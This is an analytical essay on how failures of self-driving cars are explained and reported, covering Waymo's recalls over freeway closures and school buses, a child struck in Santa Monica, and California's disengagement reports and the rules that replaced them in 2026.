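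The new incidents show that the June update was inadequate, but not that Waymo had misidentified the causes. The cars may still have failed to recognise some closures, or the new priorities may still have been wrong in some situations. The police operation on Highway 280 may have been a different problem, since the car had to respond to moving patrol vehicles rather than cones. The update may even have made incursions rarer, but an outsider couldn't tell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

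Waymo filed another recall the same day, this one over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. It arose from a collision that happened after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. If the obstruction hid the officer from the car's sensors, the car would have needed a rule for what to do when it loses sight of the person directing it, such as continuing to obey the last signal, because even perfect recognition of hand signals would not have helped at that moment. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

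### The empty cause field

NHTSA's form has a field labelled "Description of the Cause". In the three reports from 2024 and 2025, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported". It left the field blank in the flood report and in both versions of the construction-zone report.

This does not appear to break the rules. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015 edition), the federal regulation on recall reports, requires a detailed description of the defect, its safety risk, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. It has no separate requirement to state the cause.

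NHTSA does not seem to have insisted that Waymo state a cause. In its letter acknowledging the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency told Waymo to file an amended report because the company had not supplied a final remedy. The letter does not mention the blank cause field.

NHTSA's summaries also leave out some of what Waymo did disclose. The flood letter says the car may "slow and then drive into standing water", but omits that the software had detected the water. Someone who read only the letter might reasonably assume that the car had failed to see it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) leaves out both of the causes that Waymo had joined with "and/or".

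There are reasons not to make too much of the blank "cause" field. Waymo's four conditions for the pole collision are more informative than a vague entry would have been. The deadline of five working days leaves a manufacturer little time, and an early guess could mislead people. NHTSA may also know more than it publishes, since Waymo discussed the tow-truck collisions with the agency on five dates before filing its report.

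The deadline is a weak excuse for the three older reports, though, because Waymo had repaired every car before it filed them. Its engineers must have had some explanation to design the repairs, and the company published one for the tow-truck case on its blog. Tesla filled in the same field for its rolling-stop feature.

The omission matters more for Waymo than for an ordinary carmaker. Recall reports normally help owners get their cars repaired, but Waymo owns all the affected cars. In its 2024 blog post, Waymo wrote that its recall notice "serves to inform the public of a software update". Another company preparing to drive on freeways would want to know whether to test its cone detection or its planner's priorities. Waymo could have helped by reporting how many of the thirteen cars in the spring incidents had detected the closure before driving into it.

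## Waymo near schools, 2025 to 2026: passed buses and a struck child

Waymo also left the cause field blank in the report it filed with NHTSA on December 10, 2025, when it recalled its software over school buses (recall 25E084). But elsewhere in the report it explained how the cars had reached the wrong decision, in more detail than it gave for the flood or the freeway closures. Outsiders can check this explanation against later events, because Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the repair.

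A school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 cars that might slow or stop for a bus and then drive on while the signals were still active.

### How the software decided the car was in the way

Waymo's explanation has four steps:

1. The software already had features meant to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses.
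2. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. It deployed this version widely in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

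Moving out of the way makes sense when a city bus is trying to leave a stop. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus will not leave until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so the car has no reason to move for it before then.

A change in prediction can expose a mistake in a car's priorities. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner assigns a penalty of 40 × q to staying still, where q is the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, and a fixed penalty of 20 to driving past.

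| Software | q | Cost of staying | Cost of passing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictions | 0.1 | 4 | 20 | Stays |
| New predictions | 0.8 | 32 | 20 | Passes the bus |
| New predictions, passing cost raised to 1,000 | 0.8 | 32 | 1,000 | Stays |

With the old predictions, this car obeys the law only because q happens to stay below 0.5. Its priorities are already wrong, but nobody could tell by watching it. Restoring the old predictions would make the car stop for most buses again, but it would still drive off if it really were in a bus's way. Raising the penalty for passing keeps the car stopped whatever the value of q.

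Waymo's remedy resembles the last row. The company wrote that the updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo did not mention reversing the August change to prediction.

Either better predictions or better priorities could therefore have prevented a violation of this kind. The wrong priorities were the more serious failure, because the law makes no exception for a driver who is blocking the bus. Waymo wrote that the priority-vehicle features predated the August release and that the behaviour appeared only after it, though it did not state outright that the wrong ordering also predated the release. Engineers who tested the new release mainly for the accuracy of its predictions could easily have missed the problem.

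Waymo dated the first known event to September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Its engineers found the cause in October while examining a rise in how often cars passed buses. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on October 29 asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and act immediately. The next day, a Waymo safety committee approved an urgent update, which reached every affected car between November 5 and 17.

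NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation, PE25013, because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing students who were getting off. This happened on September 22, the same date as the first event in Waymo's chronology. But Waymo wrote that it had found that event through its own monitoring, and neither document links the two.

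The Atlanta car fits Waymo's explanation fairly well, because it had stopped near the front corner of the bus, where it could really have been in the way. If it was in the way, better prediction would not have kept it stopped there.

### Violations that the recall did not explain

Austin ISD has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, so it records violations unusually well. In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of Austin's violations have no published cause.

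Some of the seven may have happened before Waymo widely deployed the August software release in mid-September, since the district's videos cover August 19 to November 14, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. When NHTSA opened PE25013, it judged from the fleet's mileage and its discussions with Waymo that earlier incidents were likely.

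Koopman writes that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, and that those that stopped and then drove on generally did not reposition themselves to unblock the bus. A car that never slowed down was not yielding, so Waymo's explanation does not cover it. It may have failed to detect the signals, or it may have recognised them but wrongly determined that it did not have to stop. Koopman treats the mismatch as evidence that Waymo gave only a partial explanation. But the recall report is explicitly about cars that were "stopped or stopping", so its explanation can be right for those cars and still leave others unexplained.

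NHTSA asked for records that could separate these cases. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, the agency told Waymo to supply video of each incident, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. If those were not enough to explain the car's decision, Waymo had to add more detail from perception and planning. The agency also asked how the cars detected stopped buses and under what circumstances Waymo allowed a car to pass one.

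### The remote assistant's "No"

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its empty cars stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB gives the sequence in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report:

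1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus from behind.
3. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance with the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

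The remote assistant's answer was wrong, and the correct answer would presumably have kept the car where it was. But the NTSB's probable cause in Tempe was weak because it left out the software, and blaming only the assistant here would repeat that mistake. Waymo's software needed help with a bus flashing its lights in clear daylight, which suggests a perception problem. Waymo had also designed the system so that one mistaken answer could send the car past an extended stop arm.

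That design is part of the specification. Waymo could have required a second opinion before a car passed a possible school bus, or programmed the car to wait until the bus left. People who answer many such questions will get some wrong, so the system needs to stay safe when they do. Waiting would have done little harm here, since the car had no passengers and the bus would have left once the students were aboard.

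The preliminary report does not state what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer or what the software would have done without an answer. The assistant may have had a poor view of the signals, or may have seen them clearly and misread them. The report also does not state whether the car detected the stop arms and the assistant's answer overrode that detection, or whether the car never detected them.

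Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was moving out of the bus's way, the behaviour Waymo had fixed, so the incident does little to undermine Waymo's explanation of the earlier violations. It does show that fixing the car's priorities was not enough to keep it from passing school buses, because the corrected priorities only help if the software, or the person advising it, recognises that the bus's signals are active.

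As of September 2026, the NTSB had issued no final report on the incident. Koopman predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the report would take 12 to 24 months.

### Most of the incidents came after the repair

An earlier violation, on December 1, also came after the update. Wayne Sneed, the Austin school district's police chief, said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo passed it. He concluded that the changes had not resolved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district had also complained of five violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, but the district's videos from that month end on November 14, when some cars had not yet received the update.

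On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and why the later incidents had happened. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents reported during the earlier investigation came after November 17, 2025.

The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though a majority came after it, because the period after it was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose the cars committed two violations a week for nine weeks, and the update halved that rate for the next 35 school weeks. They would have committed 18 violations before the repair and 35 after it, so about two-thirds would have come after the repair.

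Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reported that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with real numbers. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. If that reflects how its cars have behaved, they have improved since the winter. But it would also mean that most of the later incidents happened within about four months of the November update, which makes that update look worse. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence where buses have no cameras.

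The later incidents show that Waymo's update did not stop its cars from passing school buses. Whether they also cast doubt on Waymo's original explanation depends on why the cars passed. If a car drove off because it had again determined that it was blocking the bus, the update did not fix the one problem Waymo designed it to fix. If the car never recognised the bus's signals, Waymo may have been right about the September cars and had a second problem. The January incident and the videos of cars that did not slow down make a second problem more likely than a completely wrong diagnosis.

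The November update and the December recall were a single failed fix, although Koopman counts them as two. The recall introduced no new software and only recorded the update that every car already had. Waymo filed it after Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email whether it planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Topka also asked whether Waymo would stop driving while Austin's students travelled to and from school, as the district had requested. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the software fixes were sufficient. The following April, however, the company narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) on the same day that one of its cars drove into a flood.

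Koopman argues that Waymo should also have treated school buses as outside the ODD until it could show that its cars handled them correctly. He adds that Austin has had an app for tracking its school buses since 2016, so the cars could have avoided them. Avoiding the buses would have protected students even if Waymo had misdiagnosed the problem. Avoiding moving buses is harder than closing a few flooded roads, but Waymo could have kept its cars away from them at pick-up times.

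### Were Waymo's cars better than human drivers?

In a statement to Fox 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo defended itself by claiming 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. It also said it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance around school buses than human drivers. Koopman notes that Waymo did not claim to have achieved this.

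Waymo's general safety record is good. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, which American insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities. But a car can have few crashes overall and still break one rule regularly, especially if breaking that rule rarely leads to a crash.

Assistant Chief Pickford of the school district's police force acknowledged that Waymo's 24 violations were "a small drop in the bucket" compared with the more than 7,000 that the district had issued to vehicles for passing its buses. But about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo's cars continued to pass buses illegally.

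The reply is good because every car in the fleet runs similar software, and a company that has received one citation can correct all of them. It is less fair as a measure of how often the cars break the law. One person meets a few school buses a week, while Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars safely navigate thousands of such encounters weekly, so even a very reliable fleet would eventually get a second citation.

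Koopman's estimate has a similar weakness. He divides Waymo's 24 violations by its roughly 200 cars in Austin to get 12%, and compares this with about 1% for the city's human drivers. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so it probably meets many more buses. In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus.

A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each of its cars had encountered one, but neither has published the answer. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before it decided on the recall. Those rates could help it judge how serious the problem was, but even a comparison that favoured Waymo would not show whether the software had misread the buses' signals or given them too low a priority.

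Waymo also wrote in the recall report that its sensors remained fully able to detect people while a car was passing a bus. This is true only of people the bus doesn't hide. Children getting off can step out from behind it, where no sensor on the car can detect them. The law makes drivers stop partly because they may not see a child in time.

### A nine-year-old between two cars

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had come out from behind another vehicle. No school bus was involved. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane.

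NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a nine-year-old getting out of the last vehicle in the queue. She went to the front of that vehicle and ran across the road through the gap behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

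The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane until a remote assistant called 911 and then directed it to the curb. Cruise's car in San Francisco, by contrast, had moved off by itself.

The car's speed of 17 mph was below the 25-mph limit where it hit the child, so the collision does not by itself show that the car had broken the law. However, the car had left a 15-mph school zone only about 40 feet earlier, and the NTSB has not published its speed inside that zone.

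NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency wanted to know whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" and what Waymo intended its cars to do near schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

Those questions are about the specification, and they would remain even if every component had worked. The girl got out of the car on the side away from the Waymo, then came through a gap between two vehicles. Perception could not have detected her while the vehicles hid her. A planner that drives at 17 mph until a child is detected can react too late even if it reacts quickly. Someone has to decide whether a queue of cars outside a school is itself a reason to slow down, because a child might be behind one of them.

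The published copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA lists the agency's questions about how Waymo's cars identify school zones and detect children and groups of children, but every answer is blanked out.

### The attentive driver in the model

Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. It said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to a model, Education Week reported. Waymo called the reduction in speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system.

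Engineers call such a model a reference driver. They usually start with recordings of people in real crashes and near misses, and note when each hazard became apparent and when the driver began to brake or steer. From these they estimate how quickly an attentive person responds and how hard they brake. Waymo's published model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its response time depends on how quickly the scene departs from what the driver expected.

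Other models use fixed times. In one, from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking.

To apply a driver model to a crash, engineers rebuild the event in simulation and replace the automated car with the modelled driver. The other road users move as they did in reality, and the modelled driver generally starts in the same place and at the same speed as the automated car. The simulation then shows whether there is a collision and, if so, the speed of impact.

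That method is a reasonable way to test how the car reacted. If the car and the modelled driver braked equally hard, Waymo's figures imply that the car began braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. But the simulation starts at 17 mph, so it cannot test whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A braking car's speed follows the equation

v² = u² − 2ad

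where u is its speed before braking, v is its speed on impact, a is how hard it brakes and d is the distance over which it brakes. With speeds in mph, Waymo's figures make 2ad equal to 17² − 6² = 253 for its car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled driver. If those values stay the same, a lower approach speed gives these results:

| Speed before braking (mph) | Waymo car's impact speed (mph) | Modelled driver's impact speed (mph) |
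|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 15 | Stops in time | 11 |
| 12 | Stops in time | 7 |
| 10 | Stops in time | 3 |

If the Waymo car had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped just short of the girl. A person with ordinary reactions who had already slowed to about 11 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo did. These estimates probably understate the benefit of slowing down, because a slower driver also covers less ground before starting to brake. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right-hand side, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

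Whether a careful driver would have slowed to 15 mph or less is a matter of judgement. Many people drive past schools at the speed limit or above. But drivers have most reason to expect a child to run out at drop-off time, and slowing down for a short stretch of road adds only a few seconds to the trip. For school buses, Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a "careful and competent human driver" in the same situation. That standard, applied to Santa Monica, would cover the car's approach as well as its braking, whereas Waymo credits the car for its reactions and takes its speed as given.

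Waymo's comparison is still useful evidence about perception. If the car braked earlier than an attentive person would have, it probably had little trouble detecting the girl once she was visible. Any failure is therefore more likely to have been in the speed the car chose. As of September 2026, the NTSB had published only its preliminary report on this collision too, and had not determined a probable cause.

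### A petition about Tesla's robotaxis

NHTSA is also deciding whether to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for speeding near schools. On September 23, 2026, it received a petition alleging that they exceed posted limits in active school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. The file it opened on October 9, DP26010, covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis and lists no crashes.

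If the allegation is correct, the type of failure will depend on which speed limit the software was using. The car might have missed a flashing school-zone sign or relied on a map with the wrong hours for the zone. It might also have had the right limit and exceeded it because Tesla allows some speeding to keep up with traffic. A video can show that a car was going too fast, but NHTSA would need the speed limit in the car's records to tell a perception or map error from a deliberate choice by Tesla.

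## California's disengagement reports: what companies write down as the cause

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars there to report when a human took over from the software, and why. This produced a large collection of short explanations. In 2026, the state replaced the requirement with a narrower one.

### What the old rule required

The former rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company sent the DMV an annual list of its disengagements. For each one, it gave the type of road, who had initiated the switch and a description of the facts that caused it.

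Companies had to write the description in plain language. The rule's examples of relevant facts were weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions, all circumstances outside the car. Most of them would be triggering conditions in ISO's terms. A company could report heavy rain without stating whether its sensors had failed or its designers should have kept the car off the road in such weather.

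The safety driver usually supplied the explanation. Khan, LeMaster and Najm studied the reports for the US Department of Transportation in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024) and found that drivers wrote the descriptions using prompts from their companies, which varied widely in detail. At Nvidia, the driver had to complete a survey on the reasons for each disengagement before the car would drive itself again, according to *Developing IncidentUI* (2023).

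A driver who fills in a survey straight away remembers the event clearly, but knows mainly what the car did and may not know what its software detected or predicted. A company could check the car's records before filing its report, but the rule did not require it to.

### What the entries look like

The entries are short and repetitive. Khan and colleagues counted 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 but only 542 distinct descriptions, so companies used each description about 27 times on average. The law firm Fenwick quotes two wordings in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. The table adds an older wording and three events that Khan and colleagues summarised from the 2022 reports.

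| Description | Whose wording | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Perception discrepancy" | Several companies | Perception |
| "False detection of object" | Valeo | Perception |
| "Operator takeover" | Two companies, 2014 to 2018 | Impossible to tell |
| The test car did not stop at an intersection | Khan and colleagues | Impossible to tell |
| The test car moved into a lane of slow or stopped traffic without slowing down | Khan and colleagues | Impossible to tell |
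| Another vehicle cut in | Khan and colleagues | Impossible to tell |

The two perception entries depend on the company's word, and Fenwick points out that "perception discrepancy" has no clear agreed meaning. The car that did not stop may have missed a sign or a red light, or it may have followed an instruction to roll through, as Tesla's cars did. The entry about a vehicle cutting in describes only the trigger, so the test car may have badly predicted or responded to the other driver's move, or the operator may simply have been cautious.

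None of these entries lists a wrong specification as the cause. A company could have written that its car followed a bad rule, but a driver answering a short survey would rarely know that it had.

### How researchers sorted the causes

Because the DMV set no standard list of causes, researchers created their own. Boggs and colleagues (2020), whose results Khan and colleagues summarise, started with 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. They removed about 147,000 reports from two companies that described every human takeover as "operator takeover". They also excluded planned tests, events in parking facilities, events with no clear cause or initiator, and cars outside their operational design domain (ODD). That left 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the total.

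*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* applied ISO 21448's ideas to more than 2,500 reports from 2021. It attributed 69% of the disengagements to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. Another 9% were unclear, and in the remaining 8% the system had correctly disengaged itself without any hazard. It then sorted the insufficiencies by which software output was wrong.

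Khan and colleagues read every distinct description from 2022 and 2023 and assigned each one to a category. They then counted how often companies had used each description.

| Study | Reports from | Shares by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014 to 2018 | Planning 35%, software and hardware 26%, perception 21%, environment and other road users 12%, control 7% |
| *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* | 2021 | World model 50%, motion plan 43%, traffic rules 6%, ODD 1% |
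| Khan and colleagues | 2022 and 2023 | Prediction 24%, planning 21%, system 17%, perception 17%, control 11%, localisation 9%, causes outside the ADS 1% |

The leading cause differs between studies, partly because they use different categories. The "world model" category in the 2021 study includes most perception errors, along with errors in prediction, mapping and localisation (working out where the car is). The equivalent categories in Khan and colleagues' results also add up to 50%. Boggs and colleagues had no separate category for prediction, so they had to count a wrong forecast of another driver's movements as something else.

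The results also depend on whether researchers count reports or distinct descriptions. In 2023, prediction accounted for about 30% of reports but 11% of distinct descriptions. Control was the largest category by distinct descriptions, at 28%, mainly because Bosch had started testing and wrote unusually varied entries, most of them about control.

One company can dominate the totals. Khan and colleagues classified 25% of Apple's 5,982 reports in 2022 and 60% of its 3,194 reports in 2023 as prediction. That comes to about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports from all companies. Without Apple, prediction's share of all reports would fall from 24% to roughly 2%. Prediction was therefore the most common cause almost entirely because of how Apple described its takeovers.

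Apple's figures also changed sharply, with planning falling from 32% of its reports to about 8% as prediction rose. Apple may have changed its software or tested on different roads. Its drivers may also have been describing similar events in different words, since Khan and colleagues noticed that companies had changed their prompts between the two years.

Later researchers have used software to sort the descriptions. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it to group similar descriptions from the 2023 reports, then labelled each group by hand. Khan and colleagues tested a large language model, which matched their own categories for 95% of the 2023 reports, but for at most 78% when they counted each distinct description only once. These figures measure agreement with people who had read the same short descriptions, so even a perfect score would not show that the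 model had found the true causes.

### No category for a wrong specification

None of the three studies in the table has a category for wrongly specified behaviour. The more recent *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* also lacks one. It sorts causes into perception, planning, control, hardware and software, environment and other road users, and "operator takeover". "Operator takeover" records who acted, so a takeover prompted by a perception error could fit two categories.

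The 2021 study comes closest to covering specification failures, because it uses ISO's category of functional insufficiencies, which includes insufficiencies of specification. But it sorts failures by which output was wrong, so it doesn't separate insufficiencies of specification from those of performance. Its traffic-rule category, for example, includes both cars that misread a sign and cars that broke a right-of-way rule. A car that broke a right-of-way rule may have had the wrong rule or may have failed to follow the right one.

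The planning figures probably include some specification failures. Khan and colleagues attributed about 1,000 reports from 2022 to a failure to yield to another road user, and counted them all under planning. A researcher with only a one-line description of Waymo's school bus violations would probably have classified them as planning failures too, although Waymo's account pointed to the software's priorities as the cause.

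Boggs and colleagues left out cars that were outside their ODD, which removed another possible source of evidence about specification failures. Some of those cars may have correctly handed over control, but others may have been on roads where their designers should not have allowed them.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories generally describe insufficiencies, not root causes. Their percentages show what companies wrote, but can't show how often a specification was wrong.

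### One takeover, three possible entries

In this invented example, a test car is about to pass a cyclist. The software estimates that it will leave a gap of 1.2 metres, but the true gap will be 0.8 metres. The company requires at least 1 metre, so the car stays in its lane. The operator thinks the car is getting too close and takes over.

| Who writes the entry | What they know | Cause they log |
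|---|---|---|
| The operator, straight afterwards | The car did not move over for the cyclist | Planning discrepancy |
| An engineer with the car's records | The software misjudged the gap by 0.4 metres | Perception discrepancy |
| An analyst with a simulation | Without the takeover, the car would have passed without touching the cyclist | Precautionary takeover |

The operator described the behaviour accurately but probably got the cause wrong, because the planner followed its instructions correctly using a bad measurement. The analyst is right that there would have been no collision, but that does not make a 0.8-metre gap acceptable. The engineer has the best explanation, since an accurate measurement would have made the car move over.

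A minimum of 1.5 metres would also have made the car move over, despite the perception error. Nobody listed in the table has a reason to record this. The engineer compared the car's behaviour with its specification, and would have had to question the specification itself to find the second cause.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about real reports. A disengagement blamed on route planning could come from the planning software or from bad sensor data. Readers can't tell which from the DMV's data, but someone with the car's logs could.

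### Objections to the reports

Companies differed on which disengagements to count. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out the ones where the simulation showed no harm. If the company in the example had done this, the cyclist would not appear in its report. The DMV has since described the old rule as covering "any deactivation", including precautionary ones, although its definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that some disengagements mentioned in companies' collision reports were missing from their disengagement reports.

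Companies also look better when they report fewer takeovers. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) noted that Waymo publicised an increase from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Better software could explain such an increase, but so could easier roads or a looser standard for leaving out takeovers. If a company has 20 takeovers in 100,000 miles and leaves out 15 after simulation, its figure rises from 5,000 to 20,000 miles per disengagement without any change to the car.

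A company could also improve its figure by encouraging drivers to wait longer before intervening. That would make testing more dangerous, because drivers are supposed to take over as soon as they feel uncomfortable. In *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, Skokan and Mareček (2025) found that reported disengagements were falling even as test distances grew. They treat this as possible evidence of better technology, but warn that inconsistent reporting limits comparisons between companies.

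Companies also choose which causes to report, and usually nobody outside the company can check them. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* examined 41 disengagements connected with crashes between 2015 and 2019 and attributed none of them to perception, hardware or software. This may be accurate, since a reckless driver nearby is a good reason to take over, but companies would also prefer not to report a fault in their own system after a crash.

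The reports also left out a growing share of driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements by cars operating under deployment permits, such as commercial robotaxis. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving from testing to deployment. It was back above 9 million in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

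### The case for keeping them

The reports covered events that other public records miss. For example, NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover a takeover that prevents a crash. California also required companies to explain every disengagement, even if the explanation was poor, whereas a manufacturer can leave the cause blank in a recall report.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the disengagement reports to argue, in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, that the cars still needed human drivers. The argument is fair for a company whose drivers often had to prevent collisions, but weaker for one whose drivers were only being cautious. The DMV says the reports were never designed for comparing companies.

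Many of the weaknesses could be fixed. Khan and colleagues offer their 38 detailed causes as a template for consistent reporting and suggest adding information about the road, weather and traffic. The state could also have required companies to check a random sample of entries against the cars' records and publish how often the reported cause was wrong, so that readers could judge how far to trust the rest.

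### What companies must report now

The California DMV replaced the reports under new rules, which it proposed in April 2025, revised twice, and put into effect on April 28, 2026. The department wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It adopted a measure that commenters had recommended as a way to avoid reporting routine takeovers.

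The new measure is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every time a test driver takes over in response to one. They can no longer leave out an event because a simulation predicted a harmless outcome, which closes the gap that Waymo's practice had exposed.

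California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out duties that differ by permit. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
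| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

For each system failure, the company must give the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the underlying causes. The rule now provides categories for those causes: type of software issue, type of hardware issue, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. Perception, prediction and planning failures would all count as software issues, and the rule does not list the types of software issue.

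### A takeover without a malfunction

The word "malfunction" creates a larger problem. The definition also covers degraded performance, so it probably includes a camera blinded by glare, but a car that follows a bad rule exactly as its designers intended has not malfunctioned. Suppose a test car starts to pass a stopped school bus because its software prioritizes getting out of the way, and the driver brakes. The company had to report this under the old rule because safety required the takeover, but under the new one it could argue that there was no system failure to report.

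The company's view of the cause can therefore determine whether an event appears in the data. The causes in the old reports were often vague or wrong, but researchers could still see that a takeover had happened. The new reports should contain fewer trivial events, but may also contain fewer specification failures.

The police notices should record some of these failures. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The officer does not have to know whether the car missed a sign or followed a bad rule. But the notices will leave out violations that no officer saw and those that a test driver prevented by intervening in time.

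The hard-braking reports may be more useful for identifying perception failures, because companies must include measurements. Companies must file one when a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. They must state how far away the object was, how fast the car was closing on it and what type of object the software perceived, including "no recognized object". Repeated hard braking for nothing would suggest false detections. The reports would not capture failures to brake for real objects. Uber's car in Tempe barely slowed before it hit Elaine Herzberg, so it would not have produced a braking report.

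The DMV can ask for more detail about a system failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data, steering and braking commands, and video showing what the software was tracking. Its staff could use those records to check a company's stated cause, but the public may not be able to, because companies can redact what they consider confidential business information from the data they submit.

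## Safety cases: stating in advance what would count as a failure

In a safety case, a company explains why it believes its cars are safe enough for public roads. Unlike a disengagement report, it is written before the event, so the company can't tailor it to what happened. If its claims are specific, investigators can compare them with a later crash and work out which one was false.

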